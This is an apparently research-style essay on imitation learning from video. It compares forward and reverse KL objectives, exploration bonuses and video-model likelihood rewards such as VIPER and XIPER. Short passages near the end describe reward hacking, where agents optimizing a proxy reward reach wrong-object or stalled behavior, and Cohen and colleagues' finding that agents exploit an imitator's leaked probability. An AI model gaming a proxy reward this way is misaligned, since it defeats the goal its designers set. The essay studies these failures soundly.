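A frozen ln p can't serve as the reward for forward KL because it appears in the formula only inside H(p), which the agent can't affect. The reward has to change with q. Raising q(x) slightly lowers the forward KL at a rate of p(x)/q(x), so this ratio is the right reward for the current agent. If the expert takes route A 60% of the time, the agent takes it 90% of the time, and both otherwise take route B, the reward is 0.67 for A and 4 for B. Both rewards are 1 when the frequencies match.

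As the agent takes a route less often, this reward grows much faster than the reverse-KL reward, ln(p/q). If the agent takes B once in a thousand episodes, p/q is 400 and its logarithm is about 6. But the agent collects either reward only when it takes B, so an agent that never takes B never learns that B is rewarded.

### f-MAX and FAIRL

Ghasemipour and colleagues estimate the ratio from samples. Their method, f-MAX, covers a family of divergences that includes forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. A network learns to estimate the chosen divergence between the occupancy measures of the expert and the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of the network's output. For reverse KL, this reproduces AIRL, an earlier adversarial method whose reward is the discriminator's logit, ln(p/q).

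For forward KL, f-MAX gives the reward p/q. Ghasemipour and colleagues reject this reward because its average over the agent's behavior is Σ q × (p/q) = 1 whatever the agent does, and they conclude that it provides no training signal. That seems too strong, because the average stays constant only if the reward changes along with the policy. A learner that holds the reward fixed during each update follows the gradient of forward KL exactly. Training could still be unstable, because p/q is huge for expert behavior that the agent rarely produces.

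Their alternative, FAIRL, uses

reward = (p/q) × ln(q/p)

The average of this reward over the agent's behavior is −KL(p||q), as intended. The reward peaks at 0.37 where the agent goes about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and is steeply negative where the expert goes much more often than the agent. In the two-route example, with the agent on A 90% of the time, the reward is +0.27 for A and −5.5 for B. Holding the reward fixed during an update was safe for FORM, but with FAIRL it pushes the agent further toward A, the route it already takes too often.

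FAIRL nevertheless did well in experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained each method three times on four simulated robots, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations that included actions. These are the average task rewards with four demonstrations:

| Robot | Behavior cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
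| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

FAIRL and behavior cloning both minimize a forward KL, so the direction of the divergence can't explain why FAIRL performs better. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the difference to state matching, which both AIRL and FAIRL do but behavior cloning doesn't.

The comparison between AIRL and FAIRL is inconclusive. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that either can outperform the other with enough tuning, that good settings for FAIRL can be harder to find, and that a proper test would need experts with several distinct behaviors. The learning algorithm also rewarded action entropy, and the researchers clipped the discriminator's logits. These two choices may have kept FAIRL's reward from steering the agent in the wrong direction.

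### One Gaussian, two peaks

The usual argument about the direction of the divergence comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, as in Ke and colleagues' tree example. Suppose an expert passes a tree on the left and on the right equally often. On each side, its path is centered 3 meters from the trunk, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The agent's path follows a single Gaussian whose center and width the agent can choose.

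Under forward KL, the best Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the expert's distribution. The mean is 0, where the tree is, and the variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so the standard deviation is 3.04 meters. Under reverse KL, the best Gaussian almost exactly matches one of the peaks.

| Agent's distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Passes within 1.5 m of the trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered on the tree, standard deviation 3.04 m | 1.1 | 5.8 | 38% |
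| Right-hand peak only, standard deviation 0.5 m | 35.3 | 0.7 | 0.1% |

The expert passes that close in only 0.1% of episodes. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes the same trade-off for generative models. It adds that both directions of the divergence are consistent, meaning that either recovers the true distribution given a flexible enough model and enough data.

### What leaks into the expert model

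The expert model p has the same weakness as the wide Gaussian, because maximum likelihood training minimizes the forward KL from the expert's data to the model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a transformer can't give probability to every training sequence without also giving some to similar sequences that nobody recorded. Some of this spread is necessary, since a model that gave probability only to its training clips would be useless on new ones. But as *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) points out, the likelihood measures only how much probability falls outside the training data, not where it falls.

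Suppose a model assigns 1% of its probability to videos the expert would never produce. This raises the model's loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per training video, however the 1% is distributed. But the distribution is crucial for an agent that maximizes ln p. If the 1% is spread evenly over 10^30 strange videos, it is harmless. If it all goes to one frozen video, that video has a probability of 0.01, while in the example of the expert who waits, no video with movement had a probability above 3.5 × 10^−11. The agent would then produce the frozen video every time, although it would appear in only about one in a hundred samples from the model.

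Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a related danger. Their agent maximizes a separate reward while a limit on reverse KL keeps it close to a model of a trusted person, and they show that this doesn't keep it close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, and both the model and the agent take it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the person to the model is 0.01 and the reverse KL from the agent to the model is zero, but the reverse KL from the agent to the person is infinite.

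Cohen and colleagues also predict where the leak goes. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. If it favors simple explanations, it should give more of that probability to simple behavior, and an agent can exploit this. They fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, and found evidence of both effects, although the results were bad rather than catastrophic. If a video model behaves similarly, much of the leak may go to simple behavior such as standing still. A full entropy term would limit the damage, because an agent that matched p would show the leaked behavior only with the probability that p gives it.

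### Does the direction decide?

According to the common rule, reverse KL seeks modes and forward KL covers them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection as Arenz and Neumann, that the rule assumes a policy too simple to match the target. When they replaced a Gaussian with a table of freely adjustable probabilities, minimizing either divergence reproduced the target closely.

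Their main subject is the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The model maximizes a reward R minus β times a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically its own earlier version. With a reverse-KL penalty, this is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to the target

q*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

where p_ref is the reference model. A flexible policy can reach this target, so the policy has several peaks only if the target does. The reward, the reference model and β determine that.

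Small values of β give very sharp target distributions. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the answer with the higher reward is about 2.7 × 10^43 (e^100) times as likely under the target. If the rewards are equal, the ratio of the answers' probabilities is the same as under the reference model for any β.

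GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a case where one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less probable under the reference model. The formula predicts that the preference between the groups switches at a β of about 0.13. In the trained policies, it switched at a β between 0.10 and 0.15.

With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is instead

q*(x) = β p_ref(x) / (Λ − R(x))

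as long as the reference model gives some probability to the best answers. Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing this objective is not the same as minimizing the forward KL to any fixed target, so the name promises more coverage than the penalty delivers. It can still soften the collapse a great deal. For the same two answers, with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better one is only about 200 times likelier, so the other still appears 0.5% of the time.

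*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, unintentionally supports the point about targets. It trains a generator toward a target with several peaks and attributes the generator's coverage to forward KL. But the update averages over the generator's own samples, and each sample's score is ln(target) − ln(the generator's probability), apart from a constant for each group of samples. That is the reverse-KL reward FORM uses. In a toy experiment, TMPO's generator covered every cluster of high-reward samples, while one trained by ordinary reward maximization with a KL penalty collapsed to a single cluster.

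### The same analysis with ln p as the reward

VIPER's log-likelihood reward fits this framework. If an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, the optimal distribution in GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis is proportional to exp(R/β). Setting R = ln p gives p^(1/β), the distribution derived earlier for reverse KL with an entropy weight of β. At β = 0.001, a common value in language models, an agent trained on an expert that takes route A 60% of the time and route B 40% would take B about once in 10^176 episodes.

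Adding a KL penalty toward the expert model might look like a safeguard, but p would then count twice, once as the reward and once as the reference. With reverse KL, the target becomes p^(1 + 1/β), which is sharper than p for every β. The table shows the share of episodes on route A, which the expert takes 60% of the time:

| Weight β | Entropy bonus | Reverse-KL penalty toward p | Forward-KL penalty toward p |
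|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Changing β from 1 to 0.1 has a much larger effect than changing the direction of the penalty. The direction still matters at β = 0.01, where the agent takes route B in 1% of episodes under the forward penalty and in practically none under the other two.

### Evidence from language models that direction matters

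In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) defend the common rule with experiments. They trained language models on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning often improves the first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. In one test, they built a model that answered database questions in five styles. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers had the same style, while forward KL preserved much more of the variety.

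Their main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of database questions, Bird, and also tested it on another set, Spider, and on mathematics. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No divergence penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
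| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The two directions barely differ on Bird. Forward KL's advantage appears on questions unlike those in training, where it prevented much of the forgetting.

However, the comparison changes more than the direction of the divergence. The reverse-KL penalty applied to fresh answers on all training questions. The forward-KL penalty applied only to questions the model already answered reliably, and it used correct answers stored before training. The harder questions had no penalty. Li and colleagues describe this as a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old examples. A reverse-KL penalty restricted to the same questions would have been a cleaner comparison.

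These results don't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, which describes the optimum rather than how the model changes during training. At the reverse-KL optimum, the model wouldn't have collapsed to a single style. When correct answers all earn the same reward and β is small, each style's share is roughly proportional to its original share times its success rate, so two equally common styles with success rates of 80% and 70% would end up in a ratio of 8 to 7.

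In GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment, training also narrowed the model's answers more than the optimum would. They rewarded a model equally for answering "1" or "2", and all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most chose "1", which the original model preferred. But the formula can't explain a run that ended up with only "2", so something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

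One likely cause is where the samples come from. Li and colleagues drew 16 fresh answers per question. If a style's share has fallen to one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 16 answers is 0.16%, so a penalty computed from fresh answers can do little to bring it back. Stored answers still contain the style at its original rate, which gives forward KL a practical advantage even when both directions have the same optimum.

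Other experiments found no such advantage. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematical reasoning with a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept more entropy than the task needed. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy eventually collapsed under both KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. They also prove that with either penalty, the optimum concentrates on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

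### When physics limits the agent

A language model can calculate its probability of writing any given text, which let Li and colleagues apply forward KL to stored answers. An expert's video clips don't specify which actions would reproduce them, so an agent learning from video can't calculate how likely its policy is to choose those actions. It can't directly use forward KL to avoid losing rare behavior for good, but it still faces that risk because it has to find the behavior through its own practice.

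Physical limits also make the direction matter again, even for a flexible policy. Suppose an expert crosses a ravine by a bridge half the time and by a narrow ledge the other half, and never falls. The agent is clumsier and falls in 20% of its attempts on the ledge. The expert model has leaked a probability of one in a million onto falling. The agent can choose any mixture of the two routes, but it can't match the expert, and each objective has a different optimum:

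| Objective | Episodes on the ledge | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood alone | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 11% | 2% |
| Forward KL | 50% | 10% |

Minimizing forward KL would still give 50% even if the agent fell in nine attempts out of ten, because falls add nothing to an average over the expert's videos. Reverse KL depends on the probability the expert model assigns to a fall, so the agent becomes more cautious if that probability is too low and more reckless if it is too high.

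If the expert sometimes does something the agent's body can't do, such as jumping the ravine, forward KL is infinite for every policy and can't rank them. A density model with some noise would make it finite, but no policy could reproduce the jump. Reverse KL would still rank the routes the agent can take, but it has trouble if the agent can't avoid looking different from the expert, for example because its arm is a different color. Every video the agent produces may then be nearly impossible under p, and the ranking depends on how the expert model happens to score unfamiliar frames.

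## Whether exploration bonuses can stand in for entropy

In its final form, VIPER minimizes neither divergence, because Escontrela and colleagues use an exploration bonus in place of the agent's entropy:

reward = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + c × bonus

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations it doesn't know well, while the entropy term rewards it for doing what it seldom does. These are nearly the same early in training, but they differ later because an agent can know a behavior thoroughly and still seldom perform it.

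VIPER gets its exploration bonus from Plan2Explore when it uses DreamerV3, and from random network distillation when it uses DrQ, which learns from images without building a predictive model of the environment.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each frame into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the frames the agent has seen and tries to output the same numbers. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

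bonus = ‖predictor(frame) − target(frame)‖²

The predictor's error is low on frames like those it has trained on and high on others, so a large error suggests a new kind of frame. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of examples rose.

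Rewarding an agent for errors in predicting the next frame can fail when that frame depends on chance. The agent can stay in front of a television showing static, which it will never learn to predict. If it instead predicts the output of a fixed random network, the target is always the same for the same frame, so an unpredictable next frame doesn't by itself keep the error high.

Burda and colleagues saw the difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with widely spaced rewards. Their version sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent that earned a bonus when it failed to predict what came next kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict which room it would end up in. It scored 400, while an agent using random network distillation scored 8,152.

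The bonus shrinks as the predictor learns. Burda and colleagues write that it "disappears over time", and that the policy has to use it while it lasts to reach other new states. Some of it can linger, though. Once their agents had collected every game reward they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

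The bonus is a rough measure of novelty even before it fades. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that the bonus is uneven across states at the start of training, and that a further inconsistency appears after many updates to the predictor. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to reduce the inconsistency by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

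### Plan2Explore

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) presents Plan2Explore, which measures novelty by how much several models disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used such disagreement as a reward. Plan2Explore trains a model of the environment alongside five small networks, each of which predicts the embedding of the next frame from the current state and action. The networks start with different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations. The bonus is the variance of these predictions.

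If the five networks predict 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 for a single number in the embedding, the variance is 5.5. After a lot of training, they might predict 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1, and the variance drops to 0.005.

Because the policy trains on sequences generated by the environment model, it can steer toward situations where disagreement is expected. Random network distillation, as usually applied, detects that a frame is new only after the agent has reached it.

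Chance doesn't keep this bonus alive either. Suppose the next value is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Each network trains on squared error, so each learns to predict 5. The average squared error stays at 25 forever, but the disagreement goes to zero. Sekar and colleagues interpret the bonus as an approximation to information gain, the amount that the next observation would teach the agent about its environment:

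information gain = (total uncertainty about the next embedding) − (uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the environment's rules)

### How the bonuses differ from minus ln q

| | Minus ln q | Random network distillation | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How rarely the agent currently produces a video | How badly a network has learned a frame | How much models disagree about the next frame |
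| Units | The same as ln p | Squared outputs of a random network | Squared embedding values |
| Pays for lasting randomness in the environment | Yes | Not by design | No |
| After unlimited practice | Still high for rare behavior | Near zero | Near zero |

The most important difference is that the entropy term depends on how often the agent currently takes a route, whereas a simple novelty bonus of 1/√n depends on n, the total number of visits so far. If an agent takes a route in a tenth of its episodes, −ln q for that route is 2.3 after a thousand episodes and still 2.3 after a million. Over the same period, the novelty bonus falls from 0.1 to 0.003.

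The right value of c depends on the bonus's units. In reverse KL, the optimal agent matches the expert when the entropy has a weight of 1, but a weight of 1 on a novelty bonus has no such meaning. Doubling every embedding value quadruples Plan2Explore's bonus without any change in the agent's behavior. In *PC-MLP* (2021), which tests a different bonus, a weight of 1 was too weak in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and too strong in environments that reward the agent at every step.

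Burda and colleagues keep their bonus on a consistent scale by dividing it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. This can interfere with the bonus fading over time. If the estimate covers all of training, the bonus can still shrink, but if it covers only recent experience, the estimate shrinks too, and dividing by it would make the bonus larger again.

The log-likelihood reward also penalizes unpredictable results. The full entropy of the video cancels this penalty, but neither bonus does so reliably. With the expert who usually kicks the ball, Plan2Explore rewards kicks while its networks are still learning where the ball ends up on average. Once they agree, the bonus disappears, and ln p again favors leaving the ball alone. Exploration researchers have good reason to remove the reward for noise, since their agents otherwise get stuck in front of the television.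 But an agent trained on ln p needs enough of that reward to offset the penalty exactly.

### Two routes with a fading bonus

In the earlier example, the expert takes route A in 60% of episodes and route B in 40%, so the log-likelihood rewards are −0.511 and −0.916, a gap of 0.405. Suppose the agent also receives the bonus 1/√n with a weight of 1. It tries each route once, then always takes the route that currently has the higher total reward.

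Route A gives more reward at first. The bonus for A shrinks as the agent repeats it, and soon B is worth another visit. But each visit to B shrinks B's bonus too. After seven visits the bonus for B is 0.378, which can't close a gap of 0.405 even if the bonus for A has vanished, so the agent takes A every time from then on. With a bonus weight of 10, the agent makes about 600 visits to B before it stops. A larger weight only delays this, and B's share of the episodes still goes to zero over a long enough run.

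Lee and colleagues make the general argument that a model that has learned a deterministic environment perfectly has no prediction error left, so a bonus based on its error no longer affects the policy. They argue that count-based bonuses vanish in the same way. Here, that leaves only ln p, which favors the mode.

They also find that the objective behind random network distillation has nearly the same form as their own State Marginal Matching with a uniform target, but omits a regularizing term. They think this term may explain why their method keeps exploring after the others stop. They argue that prediction-error methods approximately optimize the matching objective if one averages over all the policies from training, which the usual procedure doesn't do. Yang and colleagues, for example, output one policy at the end.

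### Two routes with a bonus that stays

A bonus that never fades changes the optimum, but it needn't bring the agent closer to the expert. Suppose some of the novelty reward remains on route B, as it did for the skull. If it settles at 0.3, B's total reward is −0.616 and the agent still always takes A. If it settles at 0.5, B's total reward is −0.416 and the agent always takes B. As with any fixed reward, no value of the bonus keeps the agent taking A 60% of the time.

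Restarting the bonus in each episode is another way to keep it from fading. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked global and episodic bonuses during training on four tasks from MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. The global bonus, which depends on everything the agent has ever seen, decayed until it was exhausted. The episodic bonus was larger for most of training and rose as the agent learned to maximize it. This bonus rewards variety within an episode, which may help against standing still, but an agent can collect it in full by following the same route in every episode. If the expert holds a pose after finishing its task, the bonus also rewards the agent for moving away from that pose.

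To keep both routes in use, the bonus has to rise again when the agent neglects one of them. One such bonus is the share of recent episodes in which the agent did not take the route. With a weight of 2, the two routes give the same total reward when the agent takes A in 60.1% of episodes, almost exactly the expert's rate. This match is a coincidence, because for an expert who takes A in 90% of episodes, the same bonus and weight make the agent take A every time. With a bonus of −ln q, where q is the share of recent episodes in which the agent took the route, and a weight of 1, the agent matches both experts' rates.

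Some evidence from language models suggests that a bonus tied to current behavior can preserve variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study models that train on their own majority answer, which tends to eliminate all other answers. On a set of mathematics problems, they added a bonus for answers that were rare in the current group of samples. The bonus prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the success rate on the first attempt. They calculated that the bonus needed two to three times the weight if they added it after the algorithm had normalized the rewards rather than before.

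### Finding a behavior and keeping it

A fading bonus can still be very useful when an agent fails to find the behavior its reward favors. In *PC-MLP*'s Mountain Car experiment, an agent that explored too little settled near the start to save motor effort. This collapse was a failure of search, because climbing the hill would have earned more reward.

The expert who waits before making a short movement shows both situations. Without discounting, the best completed task earns −27.1 at any episode length, while the reward for never moving depends on the length:

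| Episode length | Never move | Best completed task | What a fading bonus can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frames | −5.1 | −27.1 | Get the agent to try the task, which it then has reason to abandon |
| 1,000 frames | −51.3 | −27.1 | Get the agent to learn the task, which it then has reason to keep |

In the long episodes, an untrained agent's movements could easily earn less than −51.3, so without a bonus it might stand still and never discover that finishing the task earns a higher reward. In the short episodes, standing still is optimal. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's stillness alone whether it has failed to explore or found the best policy.

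Even in the short episodes, the agent may keep doing the task when the bonus fades. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps, so the policy can stay where it is if every small change to a skilled movement lowers the reward. Good final performance with a bonus is therefore also compatible with either case.

In Sekar and colleagues' original use of Plan2Explore, one policy explores for the bonus alone, and a second policy then learns the task from the collected data and the environment model. The bonus affects what the second policy can learn from but is never part of its reward. VIPER and XIPER add the bonus to the imitation reward of a single policy, so while the bonus lasts, it can also pull the agent away from what the expert does.

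### What happened without the bonus

Escontrela and colleagues varied the weight on the exploration bonus. The agents' behavior collapsed without the bonus, and weighting it equally with the likelihood reward worked best across the tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

XIPER, which extends VIPER to agents that look different from the expert, gave a more mixed result. A translation network redraws the agent's frames in the expert's style, for instance turning a gray robot orange, and the expert model scores the redrawn frames. The network is trained on unpaired footage of both bodies behaving randomly. After 10 million training steps, XIPER agents earned higher task rewards than the competing methods on most tasks. Plain VIPER handled a change of color reasonably well but failed when the agent had a thicker body.

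The agent is now rewarded for the probability of the redrawn video, so the translator becomes part of the objective. On locomotion tasks, agents with a medium-quality translator sometimes matched or beat agents with the best one, but they failed completely at balancing a pole on a cart.

Yang and colleagues tested different weights for the exploration bonus on three tasks with a color change, with three training runs per setting. Without the bonus, some tasks improved and others did much worse, including Cheetah-run, in which a simulated two-legged body has to run. A weight of 1 gave the most consistent results, and they used it in all their other experiments.

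A bonus can also hurt performance, as the tasks that improved without it show. It may have slowed learning, or it may still have been distracting the agents when training stopped. *PC-MLP* found a similar trade-off with a task reward at every step, where a bonus weight of 0.1 beat no bonus and a weight of 1 led to too much exploring.

Both ablations support using a bonus in practice, but they measure success by the task reward. Neither tested whether the trained agents showed the expert's behaviors as often as the expert did. XIPER's experts were trained agents and may have had little variety to match. The ablations also don't establish why agents did badly without the bonus. On Cheetah-run, the agent may have found a dull video that is more probable under p than running, or it may never have learned to run well enough to receive the reward for it.

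### How to tell the two explanations apart

The test that takes the least compute uses two agents that are already trained, one that learned to run with the bonus and one that failed without it. It sums ln p over recorded episodes of each agent, with the same discounting as in training. If the running agent's total is higher, the other agent failed because its search missed a better solution. If the failed agent's total is higher, its behavior earns more log-likelihood reward than the running that the bonus produced. This second result would be less conclusive, because some other way of running might still score higher.

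One could then remove the bonus from the agent that already runs and continue training. Hwang and Hwang use a similar design, starting some models with varied answers and others already collapsed. Their simplest case has ten possible answers and a pull toward equal probabilities. Only collapsed models are stable when the weight on that pull is below 0.1, and only varied ones when it is above about 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts. The comparison of starting points carries over to VIPER, but the thresholds don't, because their reward changes with the model's behavior while VIPER's p stays frozen. If the agent slows to a halt without the bonus, that would suggest the optimum is the cause. If it keeps running, that would show that running is at least stable.

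Such a test has to last a long time, because an agent that still runs after a few million steps might only be collapsing slowly. Hwang and Hwang note that a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

Sekar and colleagues' two-policy arrangement would remove most of the remaining doubt. One policy explores with the bonus until the data contain both good running and standing still, and a second policy then trains on those data with ln p alone as its reward. If the second policy stands still, the reason cannot be that its data lacked running.

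Whether a bonus produces distribution matching is a separate question. Testing it requires an expert with known variety, such as one that takes route A in 60% of episodes and route B in the rest. After training, one would run each agent for several hundred episodes and count its choices separately. If six agents out of ten always took A and the other four always took B, the pooled counts would match the expert even though no agent varied its route.

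## Whether expert likelihood leads the agent to the goal

All the objectives so far compare the agent's behavior with the expert's, but people who train robots usually want an outcome, such as a cup on a shelf. The expert's videos are only evidence of how to achieve it. A video model learns how things look and how often they happen, including the waiting, the background and the expert's mistakes.

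An agent that matches the expert's distribution also copies the expert's mistakes. If the expert drops the cup in one episode out of five, a perfect copy does too, so it earns only the expert's average task reward. NDI's running robot outscored its expert, but only because faster running was also more probable. One remedy is to train on only the best episodes. Escontrela and colleagues kept the top 50 of 1,000 episodes for each DeepMind Control task and the top 100 for each Atari game. Their agents never received the task reward, but the choice of clips presumably depended on it.

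### A grasp that lasts three frames

Even with flawless clips, the most important part of the video may hardly affect the likelihood. Suppose an expert picks up a cup in a 100-frame video, and the grasp takes three frames. Each frame has 64 codes, and p assigns each code a probability of 0.9 when the agent moves like the expert.

One agent moves like the expert but closes its gripper on air. In each grasp frame, four codes show the failed grasp, and p gives each of them a probability of 0.01. The cup stays on the table afterwards. Since p predicts each frame from the recent ones, this example assumes that it predicts a cup on the table as well as a cup in the gripper. Another agent grasps the cup perfectly but moves slightly differently from the expert in the other 97 frames, where the codes have a probability of 0.88.

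| Agent | 97 other frames | 3 grasp frames | Total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves like the expert, grasps the cup | −654 | −20 | −674 |
| Moves like the expert, misses the cup | −654 | −74 | −728 |
| Moves slightly differently, grasps the cup | −794 | −20 | −814 |

The agent that misses the cup earns about 85 more reward than the one that picks it up in a slightly unusual way. Missing the cup lowers the reward by 54, and a drop in likelihood from 0.9 to 0.892 per code in the other frames would lower it just as much.

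An agent with full control would maximize the reward by moving like the expert and grasping the cup. But if the agent can't do both, perhaps because its arm is slightly different or it is still learning, the reward favors matching the expert in the 97 ordinary frames over grasping the cup.

Reverse KL has a similar weakness. If the expert misses the cup in a tenth of its episodes, an agent that copies only those episodes, in all their variety, has a reverse KL of ln 10, about 2.3. An average error of 0.0004 per code over the video's 6,400 codes adds about the same amount.

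### Where likelihood tracked success

Despite this, likelihood has worked well as a reward in practice. Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks: 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks from RLBench. They compared it with an "oracle", an agent trained on the task reward itself.

On the DeepMind Control tasks, VIPER came close to the oracle, even though VIPER saw only pixels and the oracle could read the exact state of the simulation. It also came close on Atari, and it outperformed the oracle on RLBench. The RLBench oracle gets a reward only after a long series of correct actions, while VIPER gets one in every frame. The RLBench result therefore shows that likelihood can be easier to learn from than a sparse task reward, but not that it describes the goal better.

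VIPER even worked for a combination of robot and task that was missing from the expert videos. The researchers trained a video model on clips of two kinds of robot arm, one doing 23 tasks and the other 30. An agent then learned a saucepan task with one of the arms, although no clip showed that arm doing the task.

These are the most direct results in favor of likelihood, because the agents trained on it. But the agents also received the exploration bonus, and their behavior collapsed without it. Many DeepMind Control tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, also last for the whole episode, so nearly every frame of expert video shows the goal being met, whereas the grasp lasts three frames.

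Other evidence comes from scoring existing videos. Across 40 expert and random trajectories, Escontrela and colleagues found that higher total likelihood correlated with higher task reward. Yang and colleagues found the same across 100 expert and random trajectories of a running robot. They also scored random movements of a real robot arm with a model whose expert videos came only from simulation, and the scores again correlated with the task reward. This test is harder because all the movements were random, but they didn't train an agent on the real arm.

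*Moto* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2024) included failed attempts as well as random ones. Its model predicts motion rather than whole frames. An encoder describes the change between two frames with eight codes from a vocabulary of 128, and a transformer predicts these codes from the first frame and a written instruction. The codes leave out much of the background, which doesn't change.

Chen and colleagues collected 98 sets of three videos from a simulated robot arm. Each set contained a success, a failure and a random attempt from the same starting state. On average, the successes had clearly higher log-likelihood than the other two. The researchers suggest using this score as a reward, but they didn't train an agent on it.

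### From scoring videos to optimizing the score

A reward can rank a fixed collection of videos correctly and still teach an agent the wrong behavior, because training searches for high-reward videos outside the collection. If an expert waits before moving, for example, its episodes could easily have a higher likelihood than random movement, but an agent trained to maximize likelihood would still learn to stay motionless.

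*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This can happen because the optimized policy may behave differently from the base policy, and the correlation may not hold for that behavior.

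The usual checks can miss the problem even during training. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that perform the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the top drawer instead of the middle one. It fine-tuned a policy on Robometer, a learned reward that measures progress from camera images. Both successes and wrong-object failures became more common, though Robometer's scores still separated successes from failures overall. Training on the simulator's task-completion signal increased only the successes. Robometer isn't a likelihood reward, so this result shows a danger of learned visual rewards in general.

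Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to likelihood in *Dream2Reward*. They trained a generative model on successful demonstrations and applied it to 400 real-robot trajectories, of which 166 were failures. One score was the model's denoising energy, which measures how badly the model reconstructs what actually happened after noise is added. A low energy means the video fits the model well.

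If this score were useful, failures would fit worse than successes. When one failure and one success were chosen at random, the failure fit worse only 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Within individual tasks the average was 27.3%, so failures usually fit better, possibly because many failed attempts stalled and a stalled robot is easy to predict.

The same model did far better when Zhang and colleagues had it predict how the scene should change over the next half second, then compared the direction and size of the actual change with the prediction. The resulting score ranked failures below successes 95% of the time. It runs from −1 to 1, and a robot that stops when the model predicts movement scores about −0.3. The 95% may somewhat overstate how well the score detects failure, because all 200 human demonstrations in the test were successes and only 34 of the 200 robot attempts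 were. A score could therefore do well partly by distinguishing humans from robots.

They also trained agents on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Agents trained with their reward succeeded almost every time on both tasks. Agents trained with Robo-Dopamine, a reward that estimates progress toward the goal, solved neither. In the microwave task, the 20% of saved policies with the highest Robo-Dopamine reward succeeded 0.5% of the time.

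### A scoreboard, a ball and the lighting

Expert video may also give the agent no guidance after a mistake, because the expert never made it. Escontrela and colleagues saw this in Pong, a table-tennis video game. The opponent's score stayed at zero in all their expert clips. Once the opponent scored against the learning agent, the scoreboard differed from anything in the video model's training data for the rest of the game. The reward became noisier and the agent's play more erratic.

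Training the video model with the scoreboard masked generally made the policies more stable, even though in Pong the scoreboard is the part of the screen that shows the task reward most directly. Without the mask, the model learned what an expert's scoreboard looks like, but its training included no signal that points are good.

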